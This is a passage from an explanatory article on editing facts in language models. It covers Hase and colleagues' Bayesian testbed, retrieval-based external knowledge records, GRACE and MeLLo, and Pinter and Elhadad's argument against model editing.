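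Confidence is also difficult to edit because a model can express it in more than one way. It could show 80% confidence that Beyoncé's latest album is *Cowboy Carter* by giving that title a probability of 0.8, or by writing "I am 80% sure". Changing the probability may not change what the model writes about its confidence.

Hase and colleagues then built a simplified setting in which the right response to an edit is known. They generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences from Wikidata and made some properties depend on others, so that where people studied affects their likely occupation. A transformer with 83 million parameters learned over 90% of the 100,000 facts. They also fitted a Bayesian model, which counts how often each object appears, starting every possible object at 1.

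With invented numbers, the Bayesian model would handle the tower like this. Suppose there are 10 possible cities and the corpus has placed the tower in Paris 9 times. If an edit counts as $n$ sightings in Rome, the new probability is

$$P(\text{Rome}) = \frac{1 + n}{10 + 9 + n}$$

To raise the probability of Rome to 0.95, the edit must count as much as 341 sightings. Averaging over cities then gives the probability of each country. If 98% of things in Rome are in Italy and nothing in the other cities is, the probability of Italy becomes $0.95 \times 0.98 \approx 0.93$. In this setting, an edit is evidence with a stated weight, and the correct result is a new probability for every related fact.

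Hase and colleagues edited the transformer by fine-tuning it with a rank-one change. It always learned the edited fact, and its answers about other subjects barely changed. When the edit should have changed a dependent fact, such as a person's occupation after a change of university, accuracy fell from 97% before the edit to 1% after.

That result is stark, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the editing method. The transformer may have memorized each person's occupation separately from their university. It was also small and hadn't learned what words like "not" mean. Hase and colleagues gave the Bayesian model the true dependencies between properties, which nobody could do for a model trained on ordinary text.

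The testbed replaces independent content with something measurable, the model's probabilities. It doesn't require facts to be stored separately, because it scores only those probabilities.

### Facts kept outside the weights

Facts can be discrete if they are stored as separate records. In a retrieval system, a search component finds relevant records and adds them to the model's prompt, so updating a fact means changing an entry. In the position paper *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that each record should have five parts: its content, its form, the conditions under which it holds, its source and its status. For the tower, the content might be "located in Rome", the form a triple, the condition "from 2027", the source a newspaper report and the status "confirmed". These fields cover most of what the bare triple left unspecified.

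Some external memories can't be read this way. GRACE, for example, stores edits as vectors in a separate codebook and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Gao and colleagues don't count such memories as explicit knowledge, because nobody can read or cite a vector. These memories can also be hard to tune. In tests by Liu, Yu and colleagues, GRACE's agreement with a single event was 0.436 at one setting and 0.337 at another, barely above the unedited model's.

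External storage lets each record be stored and changed separately, but this separation doesn't extend to what the model does with the records. Changing the tower's city to Rome still leaves its country as France. MeLLo, which Zhong and colleagues built for multi-hop questions, avoids some of this problem by breaking a question into simpler ones and looking up edited facts for them. If asked for the currency of the country where the tower stands, the model could look up the city, find Rome, and supply Italy and the euro from its own weights. It could still go wrong if it asked for the tower's country directly and never looked up the city.

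The old answer also stays in the weights. Pinter and Elhadad (2023), in *Emptying the Ocean with a Spoon*, cite a test on current events in which GPT-3 often used the retrieved information but also often gave outdated answers despite it. When the records and weights disagree, a reader may not be able to tell which produced a given sentence. A fact is therefore stored once in the database and possibly several more times in the model. Space in the prompt is also limited, as the falling scores for 59 events in one prompt showed, so the search must pick the right records.

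### Whether to edit at all

Pinter and Elhadad favour retrieval because they think model editing is based on a mistake. Training teaches a model to continue text plausibly. If most people wrote that Los Angeles was the capital of California, a well-trained model should write it too, so they expect training to produce some factual errors. Some questions also need to be challenged rather than given a corrected answer. If someone asks which government agency faked the moon landing, the model should dispute the premise, and replacing the object in a triple would not make it do that.

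They also object to the scale of the task. Wikidata had about 107 million entries in October 2023, and new facts appear faster than anyone could edit them in. The longest runs of edits described above, about 20,000, would cover roughly one entry in 5,000. People tend to choose edits about popular subjects, and locality tests have the same bias. Rarely mentioned facts seem easier to dislodge, so an edit is more likely to damage them, and testers are less likely to notice. Updating everything that follows from an edit is hard even for symbolic systems, where keeping a set of beliefs consistent can be computationally intractable.

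Hase and colleagues accept much of the criticism but reject the conclusion. They argue that the task should be defined better because models in use need to learn new facts and developers need some control over individual beliefs, including those that affect safety.

Editing can also be defended more modestly, without a theory of how models store facts. A developer who wants to correct a dozen wrong answers can list the prompts that must change and a sample of those that must not, make the edits, and check both lists. The objection about 107 million entries has little force against this use. The objection about unnoticed damage still applies, and because accuracy falls on other facts about an edited subject, the second list should start with prompts about those facts. Pinter and Elhadad themselves accept editing for some narrower purposes, such as studying how models work and testing their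 robustness.
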